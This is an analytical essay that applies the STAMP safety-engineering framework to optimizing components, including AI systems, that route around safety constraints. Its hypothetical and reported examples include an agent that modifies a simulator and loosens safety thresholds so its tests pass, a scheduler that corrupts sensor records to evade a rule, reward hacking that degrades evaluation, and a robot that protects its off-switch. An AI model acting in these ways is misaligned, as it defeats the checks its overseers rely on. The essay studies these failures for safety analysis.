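# Safety Constraints and Components That Optimize Around Them

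## Safety as the enforcement of constraints

A safety constraint is a condition that the behaviour of a system, or of one of its parts, must meet to keep the system out of a dangerous state. For example, aircraft in flight must stay a minimum distance apart, and the doors of a commuter train must stay shut between stations. One school of safety engineering bases its account of accidents on such constraints. Its founding model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In STAMP, an accident happens because the design, operation or management of a system did not adequately enforce the constraints that would have prevented it.

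Some components search through possible actions, plans or designs for those that score best on an objective. A route planner does this, and so does the training of many AI systems. A constraint removes some of the options, but the component still searches the rest, and the best-scoring of these may do the same harm in a different way. It is an open question whether an engineer who works with STAMP would foresee this.

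### From chains of failures to constraints

Older accident models describe an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a pressure tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure, and fragments fly out and injure someone. An engineer using such a model prevents the accident by breaking the chain with stronger parts, spare parts in case one fails, or a barrier between events.

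Leveson grants that this works for fairly simple systems whose parts break. Her first objection is that the choice of chain is arbitrary. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 turned toward mountains near Cali, Colombia, and crashed. The pilot had wanted a radio beacon named Rozo but typed R into the flight computer, which used R for a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including the crew's haste, charts that did not match the computer's database, and the lack of a worldwide standard for such databases. Each explanation fits the events, so the "cause" an investigator reports depends on which one they pick and where the inquiry stops.

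Her more serious objection concerns accidents in which nothing breaks. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water into a reflux condenser, which carried off the heat of the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed too low to carry off the heat. The reactor overheated, its relief valve opened, and the chemicals inside escaped into the air.

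Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the release. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, draws the general lesson that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification says, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench. Safety is an emergent property that arises from how the parts of a system interact, so it can't be measured by testing the valve alone. The same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

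The reactor's design lacked the constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst begins to flow into the reactor. Leveson translates this into a software rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. Under that rule, if an alarm freezes the controls after the water valve has opened far enough, the reactor has cooling whether or not the catalyst has gone in.

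Such rules matter more as software replaces machinery. Physical limits constrain a mechanical device without anyone having to write them down, and they keep its design simple enough to understand. Software lacks these limits, which Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". She proposes that engineers impose similar discipline on software, so they must first work out what the constraints are.

A constraint also differs from a goal. Leveson separates a system's mission from the limits on how people may pursue it. A chemical plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and keeping toxins away from bystanders is a constraint on how it produces them. Missions and constraints often conflict. Air traffic controllers could move more aircraft through the same airspace by letting them fly closer together. The surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally is not to build one, and the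 most effective of the other protections also make the bomb less likely to detonate when its owners want it to. Most safety constraints reduce performance somewhat, and engineers have to decide how much to give up.

### The control loop

In STAMP, control enforces the constraints. In the batch reactor, the computer is the controller, and its control actions are the commands that open and close the two valves. The controlled process is the reactor with its condenser, and the feedback is the measurements that sensors send to the computer.

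Feedback affects the next command through the process model, which is the set of assumptions the controller, human or automated, holds about the process. A thermostat's model may contain one or two variables, while an air traffic control system's contains a great many. In software, the model is part of the program's logic and stored values; in a human operator, it is a mental model. Either way, it has to include the current state of the process, the relationships that should hold among its variables, and the ways its state can change. The controller uses the model to select a command, the command changes the process, new measurements update the model, and the loop repeats.

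Accidents often follow when the process model doesn't match the process. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its landing legs to detect touchdown. The legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during descent, and the programmers had been led to believe that such a signal meant the craft had landed. The software's process model changed to "landed", and the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. In other accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators saw an indicator showing that a valve had received power and took it to mean that the valve had moved.

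From the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, Leveson takes four conditions that a controller must meet:

1. It must have a goal or goals, such as keeping a variable at a set point.
2. It must be able to affect the state of the system.
3. It must be a model of the system, or contain one.
4. It must be able to ascertain what state the system is in.

Her 2011 book calls these the goal, action, model and observability conditions. The batch reactor's computer could operate the valves and read its sensors, but it had no instruction to maintain the relation between catalyst and cooling water.

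All four conditions apply to the controller. They require only that the controlled process have a state the controller can read and change. That is enough for a reactor vessel, which has no objective and responds to a closed valve according to chemistry alone.

Most systems contain many control loops stacked in a hierarchy, which engineers call the control structure. Legislatures constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and so on down through managers and operators to automated controllers and the physical process. Feedback travels back up as reports, audits and sensor readings. A component in the middle is both a controller and a controlled process. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an airliner's automation takes commands from the flight crew and commands the brakes and other physical systems. STAMP can therefore include controlled components with goals of their own, and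 Leveson knew that people in such positions adapt their work to the pressures on them.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies these assumptions to a design, ideally before it is built. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to those losses, and the constraints that would rule out the hazards. Second, they model the control structure. Third, they work out when each control action would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for the causes and write them up as loss scenarios.

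The handbook's running example is the braking of an airliner after it lands. It shows how the basic terms fit together:

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The loss of something that people with a stake in the system value, when they find that loss unacceptable | Death or injury |
| Hazard | A system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions | The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground |
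| Safety constraint | A condition on the behaviour of the system or a component that must hold to prevent a hazard | The aircraft must slow down at a set rate within a set time of landing |
| Unsafe control action | A control action that, in a given context and worst-case environment, leads to a hazard; failing to give a needed command also counts | The automatic brake controller gives no brake command as the aircraft rolls down the runway |
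| Loss scenario | An account of the causes that lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard | The wheel-speed signal drops to zero for a moment during anti-skid braking, the controller's process model registers a stopped aircraft, and no brake command follows |

The words "worst-case" in these definitions mean that an analyst cannot dismiss an unsafe control action because the pilots would probably notice or because a backup system exists. Leveson and Thomas want the action prevented anyway, since the pilots may react too late and the backup may not work.

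They also report that, in comparisons with older methods of hazard analysis, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method and cite only workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim deserves some caution. Their explanation is still plausible. A method that starts from component failures will tend to miss accidents like the one at the English plant, where no component failed.

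### Optimizers and specification gaming

An optimizer is a component that selects among options by how well they score on an objective. The options may be actions, plans, designs, or neural network weights. Simulated annealing, a common search algorithm, is a simple example. It constructs a candidate solution, scores it, and repeats this over many rounds until it outputs a good one. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* uses simulated annealing as its standard case of optimization by selection. Natural selection is another of its cases, and is much more powerful than a filter that sorts its candidates only once.

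The word "optimizer" describes how options are selected and doesn't imply that whatever selects them has understanding or intentions. Simulated annealing and natural selection are both optimizers, though neither has a mind. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without requiring a separate agent, as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances.

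*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines "optimizer" more strictly, as a system that searches internally and explicitly represents the objective it searches by. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the cap's designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Under this definition a learning algorithm is an optimizer, while the neural network it produces may or may not be one.

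That distinction helps predict what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions, but it leaves out too much for the study of safety constraints. A trained robot controller may turn sensor readings into movements without comparing alternatives, yet a learning algorithm selected it because its movements scored well. If the algorithm found a loophole during training, the finished controller can keep using it. So the broader sense has to cover both a planner that searches while it runs and a trained component considered together with the training that shaped it.

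AI researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where an optimizer satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, gives the example of a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward, the score that training is designed to raise, depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the red block upside down also raises that face and is much easier to learn than stacking, so the arm learned to flip the block.

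*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes the experiment. Random movements almost never produce a finished stack, so the researchers gave rewards along the way: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because they assumed that only a brick in the arm's grip could be that high. In one version, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so the arm could collect the reward by flipping the brick. In another version, the arm did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

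Popov and colleagues mention these cases in passing and do not say how often they occurred. They were able to fix them, and their final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The episode is evidence that a small error in an objective can redirect the course of training, and that such errors can sometimes be corrected.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which did its job. The batch reactor's computer also did exactly what its specification required, but the bad outcome came about differently than with the flipped block. The reactor overheated because an oil warning happened to arrive in the short interval between the catalyst and the cooling water, and the plant might have run for years without that coincidence. Flipping the block required no such coincidence, because training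 tried a great many movements and reinforced those that scored, which made it likely to find an easy way to score.

How likely a component is to get around a constraint depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly selection favours high-scoring options. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a powerful learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one can end up closer to what the designer intended. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the image of pressure to the original wording of Goodhart's law, according to which a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

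The pressure on a constraint is the score that an optimizer could gain by getting around it. If the best of all options scores 10 and the best permitted option scores 7, the pressure is 3. If the best of all options is permitted, there is no pressure, and the constraint will hold without much effort. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. It argues that controls that restrict a system's autonomy remove high-scoring courses of action, so optimization favours resistance to the controls. Measurements of trained systems are needed to establish how far this prediction holds.

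Engineers have begun to apply STAMP to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it as a framework to study how people might lose control of systems that contain AI. The paper acknowledges that AI components differ from human ones in many important respects, and that its authors know of no hazard analysis guaranteed to find every hazard.

The reactor illustrates one possible difference. Suppose an optimizer controlled the two valves to maximize the profit from each batch, and cooling water cost money. The rule requires it to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Barely opening the water valve is the cheapest way to satisfy this rule. An analyst can respond by setting a minimum flow rate, and a careful user of STPA would probably have set one from the start, because the method includes a check for commands that are the right action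 but don't go far enough. The optimizer would then search for the most profitable setting that the amended rule still allows.

Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and they expect analysts to look for commands that go astray or that the recipient disregards. The optimizer at the valves, however, complies with the constraint as written and still reaches the hazard. The narrow claim to test is therefore that an analyst who uses STAMP to check whether a system enforces its constraints may never examine how the constrained component responds to them.

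## Why a blocked optimizer takes the nearest open route

A constraint removes some of an optimizer's options, so the optimizer chooses from those that remain. Let X be the set of options available to a component, U the score it maximizes, H the set of options that lead to a hazard, and B the set of options that the constraints block. The component selects the option in X but outside B that scores highest on U.

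Harm follows if that option is in H, which happens whenever some harmful option outside B scores higher than every safe option outside B. This condition doesn't depend on what proportion of H the constraints cover. An engineer might block 99 of 100 harmful options, and the component will still do harm if the last one outscores every safe option left open. An engineer can also leave a harmful option open without causing harm if an open safe option scores higher. Blocking safe options by mistake can make harm more likely, since it may lower the score that a harmful option has to beat.

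If a component picks at random, its chance of causing harm is the share of remaining options that are harmful, so each harmful option an engineer blocks makes it safer. Ordinary wear is closer to this case, since reinforcing one joint does not usually make the metal more likely to crack at another.

### Five plans for a warehouse

The following example and its numbers are invented to show the difference. A scheduler assigns routes and speeds to the robot vehicles in a warehouse to maximize the number of parcels they move per hour. It has five plans to choose from.

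| Plan | What happens | Parcels per hour | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicles drive fast past staff | 120 | Yes |
| B | Vehicles speed between sensor readings | 117 | Yes |
| C | The scheduler gets the aisle recorded as empty, and vehicles drive fast | 112 | Yes |
| D | Vehicles slow down near staff | 95 | No |
| E | Vehicles stop | 0 | No |

In a trial, the designer sees the scheduler use plan A and blocks it with a rule that no sensor may register a vehicle above the speed limit in an aisle recorded as occupied. The scheduler switches to plan B, in which vehicles accelerate after one reading and brake before the next. The designer blocks B by installing sensors that read continuously. The scheduler then switches to plan C, in which the aisle is recorded as empty while staff are still in it, so the rule does not apply. Once the designer blocks C, the scheduler uses plan D.

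| Plans blocked | Optimizer's choice | Optimizer's probability of harm | Random component's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 1 | 3/5 |
| A | B | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B | C | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, B and C | D | 0 | 0 |

The designer would see steady progress with the random component, but with the optimizer, the first two blocks only change which harmful plan the scheduler uses, and the probability of harm stays at 1. A designer who judges safety by counting the dangerous plans excluded will therefore overestimate how safe the scheduler has become.

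The size of the gap between C and D doesn't matter either. If D moved 111 parcels per hour, the scheduler would still choose C to move one more. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the general claim that optimization will accept arbitrarily large losses in whatever the objective omits for arbitrarily small gains in the objective.

Plans B and C also call for different remedies. B exploits a gap in a check but leaves the check intact, so a better sensor closes the gap. C corrupts the information that the check relies on. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two similar regimes. In the first, an agent shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, and its overseers can respond by measuring more. In the second, the agent spends some of its resources making its work harder to evaluate, and a capable agent may degrade the evaluation faster than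 its overseers can improve it. The paper offers the second regime only as a conjecture. If the conjecture is right, extra sensors are a sound response to plan B but may be wasted on plan C, since the scheduler can influence what the records contain.

### What a constraint costs the optimizer

The pressure on the warehouse's constraints is the output the scheduler loses by obeying them: 3 parcels per hour with A blocked, 8 with A and B blocked, and 25 with all three blocked. The pressure is lowest when the constraints do nothing for safety. If a safety rule barely reduces an optimizer's output, the manager therefore has reason to look closely at the new plan. It may be a safe substitute, or it may be plan B, which is no safer than plan A.

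Many constraints limit a quantity instead of forbidding named plans. For these, mathematicians have a standard measure of pressure. Suppose a component maximizes U(x) while keeping some quantity g(x) at or below a limit b, and let V(b) be the best score it can reach under that limit. Where V is smooth, the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, written λ, is the rate at which the best score rises as the limit loosens:

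λ = dV/db

The method of Lagrange multipliers subtracts λ(g(x) − b) from the score and looks for a point where small changes in x no longer alter the result. At that point, any small step that would raise the score also pushes g(x) past the limit, and the score rises by λ for each unit of excess. Economists call λ a shadow price. If b is a firm's supply of some raw material, λ is the most the firm should pay per unit for a little more of it.

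Suppose plan D caps vehicles at 1 metre per second near staff, and raising the cap to 1.1 would increase output from 95 to 97 parcels per hour. The cap's multiplier is then about 20 parcels per hour for each extra metre per second. If tight corners already kept the vehicles below 0.8 metres per second, the cap would not bind, so loosening it would gain nothing and its multiplier would be zero. The manual for the optimization software AIMMS notes that non-binding constraints in general have a multiplier of zero.

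The multiplier is also the minimum size of a penalty that could replace the cap. If the designer instead subtracted 15 parcels per hour for each metre per second over the limit, exceeding it slightly would still give a net gain, because the extra speed adds 20. Some training methods adjust such penalties automatically.

The multiplier is a limited measure of pressure because it measures only the effect of loosening one limit slightly. Plan C gains 17 parcels per hour over plan D by making the cap inapplicable, and the slope at the cap doesn't reflect that gain. A high multiplier also doesn't mean that a way around the constraint exists. An analyst could use multipliers to decide which constraints to examine first, but would then have to search separately for routes around them.

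### Why more options bring the problem back

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem, and his argument appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most similar to the forbidden one but not covered by the prohibition.

In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After the programmers add computing power, it discovers the option of giving people heroin and starts planning to do so. The programmers notice in time and attach a large penalty to administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. As they add more penalties, it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do it,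 then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. When it becomes more capable again, it finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goals.

In each round, the best option under the current score turns out to be harmful, and the programmers add a penalty that covers it. The best of the AI's current options is then acceptable. But when the AI gains more options, the best one is again harmful and closely resembles the earlier one, with just enough difference to avoid the penalty. The two are similar because heroin scored well for its effect on the brain, and a penalty on heroin doesn't stop other things with that effect from scoring well.

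The warehouse example shows why growth matters. Suppose the scheduler at first has no influence over the aisle records, so plan C is unavailable. Blocks on A and B are then sufficient, and the scheduler uses plan D for a year without incident. Then a software upgrade connects it to the system that keeps the records, which makes plan C available. Plan C moves 112 parcels per hour, against 95 for D, and neither block covers it. The year of safe operation gave the designer good evidence only about the four plans the scheduler had before the upgrade.

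Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold:

1. The component searches for options by their consequences, or in some other way that can lead from a blocked option to a similar one that meets the same criterion.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant neighbour of the blocked option.
3. The designers have not given the component a complete and exact definition of what they value in that domain.

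He argues that the second and third conditions usually hold outside games, because human concepts compress a lot of information. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. The instruction "do this, but not in a harmful way" would be enough for a system that already had the full concept of harm. For a system without it, programmers have to convey the boundary through penalties and labelled examples, each of which covers only a small part of it.

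Real cases of repeated patching are rarer than thought experiments. Douglas Lenat described one from a naval wargame that he entered with designs from his program Eurisko. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, quotes his account. The rules required each fleet to hold back a fraction of its tonnage as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics suggested using warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed this, though players had used the manoeuvre only in desperation. From 1982 the tournament's directors made the exchange slower. By Lenat's account, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. The sequence is the one Yudkowsky's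 argument predicts, though this is one competitor's recollection, and Lenat worked with the program instead of leaving it to search alone.

### Whether a longer list of prohibitions would do

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the general form of this argument the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring about some result, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that prevent that result or an equivalent one. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell answers that the robot could leave the switch working and surround it with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who approached.

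He compares the task to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have tried to do for thousands of years. He finds the same pattern in liability law. If owners are liable for whatever their robots do, a robot loyal to an unscrupulous owner has an incentive to avoid detection, as in plan C.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the principle states. Tax law is full of loopholes, yet governments still collect most of their revenue through it, partly because many taxpayers have few ways to avoid tax. Employers, for example, deduct it from wages before paying workers. Searching for loopholes can also help the people who write the rules. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) notes that only a handful of studies have looked for loopholes in tax law in advance, while far more have focused on detecting non-compliance afterwards.

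Human loophole-seeking also differs from an optimizer's in that it takes a good understanding of another person's goals. *Loopholes*, a study of how people use them, describes a loophole as an intentional misunderstanding in which someone does what another person said instead of what that person wanted. The warehouse scheduler can select plan B without modeling what its designer wanted, because plan B is the highest-scoring plan left.

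Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much a designer would have to specify. In their model, a designer gives an agent an approximate objective that scores outcomes, and the agent, which knows its environment well, maximizes it. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do much damage, because it could hardly write a change that the utility would accept. Marklund and colleagues add that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but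 that the difficulty is the number of possible failures.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about what the designer really wants:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimizing an arbitrary objective. When p is small, any given outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to specify many acceptable ones.

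The size of the bound depends heavily on these two quantities. If the best outcome scores 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary objective scores 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many digital photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within known clusters of outcomes, but not between them. The result makes the argument precise but doesn't establish how large the problem is in practice.

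A different kind of limit applies when the options are computer programs. Suppose a gatekeeper must check each program before it runs and approve only those that never perform some forbidden operation. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no finite set of rules, each backed by evidence that a machine can check, approves every safe program and no unsafe one. The proof uses a program that works on a puzzle and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so such a set of rules could be used to determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

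Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see the violation, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program. A gatekeeper that must answer in finite time and rejects only proven violators will therefore let some unsafe programs through. Accepting only programs with a proof of safety prevents this but also excludes some safe programs, as allow-lists do. A time limit makes every program checkable in principle, but for some programs the check takes about as long as running them for the whole period. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction depends on adversarial programs and is not typical of random ones. Random testing would thus overstate how well a gatekeeper will perform against a search for programs that pass.

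### Where the argument fails

The argument does not apply to small domains, because someone can check every option. In Yudkowsky's example of noughts and crosses, if a designer forbids a program to play in the centre, no other square works almost like the centre while falling outside the definition of it. The five-plan warehouse is also a small domain, which is why three blocks were enough. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block worked in a slightly richer domain, and its designers still managed to correct the rewards. A real scheduler that sets the speed and route of every vehicle at every moment has far too many plans for anyone to list.

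The explanation also fails for components that do not search. If engineers block one output of a fixed lookup table, the table does not produce a substitute. Trained neural networks are harder to classify. If engineers restrict a network after training without changing its weights, it may have no means of finding a new route, unless it learned to plan. If training continues under the restriction, the learning algorithm searches for one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system with frozen weights is not explicitly optimizing an objective, and they leave open when such a system is safe.

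Search can also be weak. In one model, a parameter called optimization pressure sets how far the score may pull the agent away from a harmless default. Under mild conditions, some positive amount of pressure does better than the default, even when the objective contains very little information about what the designer wants. A limited optimizer can therefore be useful before it becomes dangerous, although the theorem does not give the level of pressure at which to stop.

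The last exception is an objective that already captures what matters. Chess is too complicated for people to identify the winning moves, yet programmers don't have to keep forbidding bad ones, because the rules define checkmate exactly. Suppose the warehouse designer subtracted 50 from the score of every plan that endangers staff. A, B and C would fall to 70, 67 and 62, and the scheduler would choose D without any blocks. But the deduction has to depend on the danger itself. If it depended on recorded speeding near staff, only plan A would lose points, and the scheduler would choose B.

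An objective can omit something important without causing harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, every feature of the world uses up limited resources, and an optimizer whose objective covers only some features eventually drives the others to their lowest possible values. Neth points out that this need not leave anyone worse off. In his example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the optimizer started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if it started with 2 of each.

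The difference depends on how far beauty could fall before reaching its lower bound, and a safety constraint can raise that bound. Suppose a designer requires at least 2 units of beauty. The optimizer then ends with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6, close to the maximum of about 6.6. The constraint covers every route to the loss of beauty because it sets a minimum for something people care about instead of listing the ways to destroy it. It works only if someone can measure beauty, and designers often leave a feature out of an objective because it is hard to measure.

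### "Maximize X except Y"

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted most of Yudkowsky's reasoning but doubted that it mattered. In a comment below the Arbital entry, he wrote that nobody was likely to build a system that maximizes some quantity X with an improvised penalty to rule out some bad solutions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He argued that designers who cannot explicitly define what they want have to build something that does not maximize an explicit definition. He expected reasonable people to work on designs that might succeed, or that fail for subtle reasons. He saw the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem as a reason to reject designs that maximize an explicit definition, and saw little point in treating it as a separate problem to solve.

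Yudkowsky replied that his real disagreement with Christiano was probably over whether advanced AI systems would maximize anything over a rich set of options. Christiano favoured systems that choose actions by how much an overseer would approve of them. Yudkowsky bet that such a system would also maximize over a rich set of options once someone spelled out its design in more detail. He said he would edit the entry to clarify that the problem arises from this kind of maximizing in domains where people cannot specify their values exactly.

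Christiano may be right that people who design advanced AI from first principles would not choose a "maximize X except Y" design. But in safety engineering, Leveson describes a system in a similar way, as a mission with constraints on it. That description is harmless as long as no part of the system searches for solutions on its own. If a company installs an optimizer and gives it the mission as its objective, the company has built the design Christiano thought nobody would choose, possibly without anyone deciding to.

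### Learning the general rule from examples

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong looks for a way to keep patching a system and still escape the cycle of patches and workarounds. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one, then a red one. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer the general rule that it should not break vases. More ambitiously, a system might learn from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it should not imprison small children. He leaves open whether any collection of patches could support so broad a generalization, and whether the system might learn to manipulate its owner instead.

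One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to settle on simple patterns that extend beyond their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button, and a system that learned this would try to control the button. In a later comment, apparently Armstrong's own, the author says he no longer really agrees with the post but gives no reason.

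A rule learned from patches improves on a list of them because it can block options that nobody has thought of, but even a rule that is right almost everywhere can fail against an optimizer. Suppose that 10,000 harmful options score higher than the best safe one, that another 10,000 options are safe, and that a learned rule misses one harmful option in a thousand and blocks no safe ones. About ten harmful options remain open. A component choosing at random from the open options would pick a harmful one about once in a thousand tries. An optimizer picks a harmful option if even one remains, and if the misses are independent, the chance of that is above 99.99 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rule that misses only about one harmful option in a million. The exact figures would differ in practice because the misses would probably cluster, since a rule that misses one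 option tends to miss similar ones. An engineer who measures the rule's average accuracy on randomly chosen cases would still learn little about how it performs on the highest-scoring ones.

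## What safety engineers already say about working around rules

Safety engineers were studying people as components that search for better options within a set of rules long before anyone put AI in a control loop. A maintenance crew, a ferry captain and a plant manager all have targets to meet and rules to keep, and they learn from experience which rules take the most time or money to follow. If the existing theory of how people adapt also covers optimizers, an analyst who knows STAMP already has the right tools.

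### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gave the account of adaptation that Leveson later built on. He had studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where his group started by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. The group often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out.

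Rasmussen's model starts from the fact that no set of instructions specifies everything a worker does, so the worker still has to choose how and when to do the work. People make these choices through what he calls an adaptive search, guided by workload, cost, the risk of failure and even the pleasure of exploring.

The possible ways of working form a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the firm fails economically. Past the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the safety boundary, the limit of what Rasmussen calls functionally acceptable performance, and accidents happen past it.

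Inside this space, managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers find easier ways of doing things, which moves it away from excessive workload. Local conditions vary from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different methods. Rasmussen compares these variations to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. The variations have no overall direction, but people tend to keep the ones that save money or effort, so the work drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. If it crosses that boundary and cannot return, an accident may follow.

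The drift is hard to see because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. A worker who skips one safeguard saves time immediately, and nothing bad happens because the other safeguards still work. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on whether people in other departments have kept their own safeguards in place.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions by people who were each trying to save money in their own area and could not see the combined effect. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port with a different berth and were pressing the crew for time, and the docking procedure changed.

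Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins will solve the problem, because people tend to use them up. He cites studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary, but only while they last. He prefers to make the boundary visible to workers and let them practise coping near it.

He also describes how American law moved away from detailed rules, which regulators typically need six to ten years to write. The "general duty clause" instead requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. It covers dangerous practices that regulators have not thought to list, though critics worried that it was too loose to enforce.

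The evidence for the model comes mostly from accident investigations. An investigator who starts from a disaster will usually find a series of decisions that led to it, and Rasmussen does not count the firms that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. The accidents support his account of how drift happens, but they can't show how often it ends in disaster or how long it takes.

### Adaptation in STAMP

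Leveson built this idea into STAMP in the 2004 paper that introduced the model. She writes that adaptation is not random but "an optimization process depending on search strategies", a point she credits to Rasmussen, and concludes that it should be predictable and potentially controllable. People and organizations can adapt safely within the area that the safety constraints enclose. But their search for better performance will usually bring them to the edges of that area, and they will sometimes cross them unless something enforces the constraints. This description would also fit the warehouse scheduler.

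Some of her evidence comes from field studies of nuclear power plants, which repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, even though one might expect people there to follow procedures exactly. The violations looked rational given the workload and the time available. Rasmussen explains that whoever writes an instruction often has a single task in mind, while the operator is doing several at once.

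Investigators can therefore define an operator's error as a departure from either the written procedure or the effective procedure that experienced operators normally use. If they use the written procedure, they will easily find a violation after any accident. Leveson thinks this helps explain why 70 to 80 percent of accidents are blamed on operator error.

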